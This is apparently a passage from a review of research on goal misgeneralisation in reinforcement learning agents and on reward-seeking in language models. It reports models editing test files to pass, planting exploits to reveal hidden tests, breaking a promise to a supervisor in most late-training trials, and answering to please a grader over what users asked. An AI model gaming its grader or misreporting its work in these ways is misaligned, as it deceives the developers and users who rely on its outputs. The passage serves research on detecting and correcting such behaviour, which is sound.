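The CoinRun agent's behavior was consistent with two goals, going right and reaching the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet its critic, the network that estimates value, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were about the same with and without a coin in view. The agent's policy and value function had therefore learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin. Even an accurate value function would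 not guarantee that the policy had learned the right goal.

Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error only if the designer cared about shape, which the reward never indicated. A different agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

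Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether an agent is pursuing any goal. They calculate how probable its path would be for an agent heading to one of many possible goals, and compare this with the path's probability under simple rules that react to whatever is directly ahead. They define an agent as having misgeneralised its goal if the goal explanation fits better but reward is low. In a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that paths to the old target were goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that wandered until it came across a memorised route. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

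### Why agents learn one goal rather than another

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, either because those goals depend on simpler features or because agents make progress toward them more often. For example, an agent that must pick up a key before it can open a chest makes progress toward collecting keys more often than toward opening chests.

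Agents trained with the same rewards for the same goals can also end up pursuing different things if they train on those goals in a different order. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how strongly agents prefer features such as the colour red or a diamond shape after training on goals with particular features. Training on one feature could raise or lower an agent's preference for another. In two-stage training, reversing the stages could significantly change the final preferences if the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they didn't.

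### Training on levels chosen by regret

Rare exceptions in the training data may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the mark in the grid is at (4,3) in 99% of episodes and at (5,1) in the rest. An agent that always goes to (4,3) succeeds 99% of the time, so a training run that stops once the success rate reaches 99% may produce this agent.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose reward. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training's margin of error, an agent with the wrong goal can still score well enough to meet the training standard.

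Their remedy changes which levels the agent practises. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize that highest regret. In the grid, the adversary would choose only episodes with the mark at (5,1), where the agent now fails every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a given margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best possible for any mix of the available levels.

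The experiments used three maze tasks, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore seems specific to that game. In the task where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.

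Existing methods must estimate regret because they don't know the best possible return. A common estimate takes the highest return the agent has ever had in a level and subtracts its recent average. In the keys-and-chests task, agents were unlikely to do well by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this estimate could make a large regret look small. ACCEL, a regret-based method that also makes small edits to levels, did worse than ordinary training in this task. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return, it was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

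If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can help only by creating some. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, where the designer may not have thought it through. Other methods need less from the designer. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that generalised to pursuing the coin after continuing to learn in the test levels without reward information.

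### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

"Get the reward" is another goal that fits everything an agent experiences in training. It may even seem the obvious one, since textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that agents usually won't learn it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His argument is about policy-gradient training, the kind used in CoinRun, and goes roughly as follows:

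1. Reward affects the agent by changing its weights. After a reward, training makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations.
2. Training mainly strengthens computations that were already active. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, these are the ones that recognise rubbish and guide the arm.
3. Early in training, the robot has no concept of reward, so it has no reward-directed computations to strengthen.
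4. By the time it can understand that pressing a certain button would deliver reward, it is already disposed to put rubbish away. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, which would leave more rubbish on the floor, so it has a reason not to press.
5. The trained robot will therefore mainly pursue things that went along with reward, such as a clean floor, and not reward itself.

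Turner argues that although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it doesn't favour agents that aim for reward over agents that aim for something that always accompanies it. If the target is the only red object, for example, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He also points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

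The first step describes how the algorithm works and is hard to dispute. Whether the later steps hold depends on the agent and its training. A Q-learning agent that keeps a table and tries every action in every state will find the reward button and learn to press it. Turner responds that real agents don't explore so thoroughly. The type of training algorithm doesn't settle whether an agent will seek reward either, since the Sokoban network learned to plan without a planning algorithm. A similar network that also represented reward might plan to get it.

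Step 3 is doubtful for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The essay *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* compares this to a known problem in psychology, where participants guess a study's purpose and change their behaviour to match. A language model can reason about what its training rewards, and training strengthens this reasoning if it improves scores. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this, and he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

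### Evidence of reward-seeking in language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a broader tendency than Turner does. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. The definition covers both models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to their weights.

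The researchers changed the model's beliefs about what its grader prefers by training it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. Simply telling the model in the prompt would be a less reliable test, because it may suspect a trick. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code and that users prefer another, while a second copy read the reverse. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often the model used a style when the grader preferred it than when the users did. The grader and users had to have opposing preferences because, in early tests with only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

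The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

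Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

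Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. That rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but stayed high when it believed that only the company's leadership wanted honesty.

Learning to cheat during training had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. In one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average preference for the grader's style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

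These results are good evidence that language models can come to act on beliefs about their graders. They don't establish that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because a model that breaks its promise still completes the task. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively, so failing to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret.

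Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's readings because it comes from an intervention. They also cite a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

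More varied training may not correct reward-seeking as it corrected the CoinRun agent. Moving the coin works because an agent that always runs to the right then loses reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward in every situation the grader scores, so its regret is zero and an adversary searching for high-regret situations won't find any. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model scores higher than one that does what the developers intended, and training reinforces reward-seeking.

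### Whether an explicit goal removes the problem

Giving an agent its goal as an input specifies the goal unambiguously, but the agent still has to learn what the input means. Suppose the grid agent receives its goal as coordinates and practises reaching only (4,1), (4,2) and (4,3). It can earn full reward by reading only the row number. Given (5,1), it may walk to (4,1) and stop. Practising goals in both columns would correct this error, as varying the coin's position did in CoinRun.

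The rule for judging success can also be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions that give some credit for an intermediate step. In its main example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If waiting at the intermediate step gives just a twentieth of the large reward on average, the agent collects more reward by staying there forever.

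*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator for agents that propose their own targets. It judges whether each target is feasible and can reject those that aren't. This should reduce the pursuit of impossible targets, provided the estimator works in unfamiliar situations. It would not stop an agent from going to (4,3) when the mark is at (5,1), because (4,3) is reachable.

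Language models can interpret many goals without special training, but may not prioritize them. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grids tended to move toward a useless key even though its prompt stated the goal. It could use keys properly, and succeeded in every run where a key opened a door on the way to the goal.

The o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an even simpler case, chosen as an illustration. The prompt asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but also contained a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.
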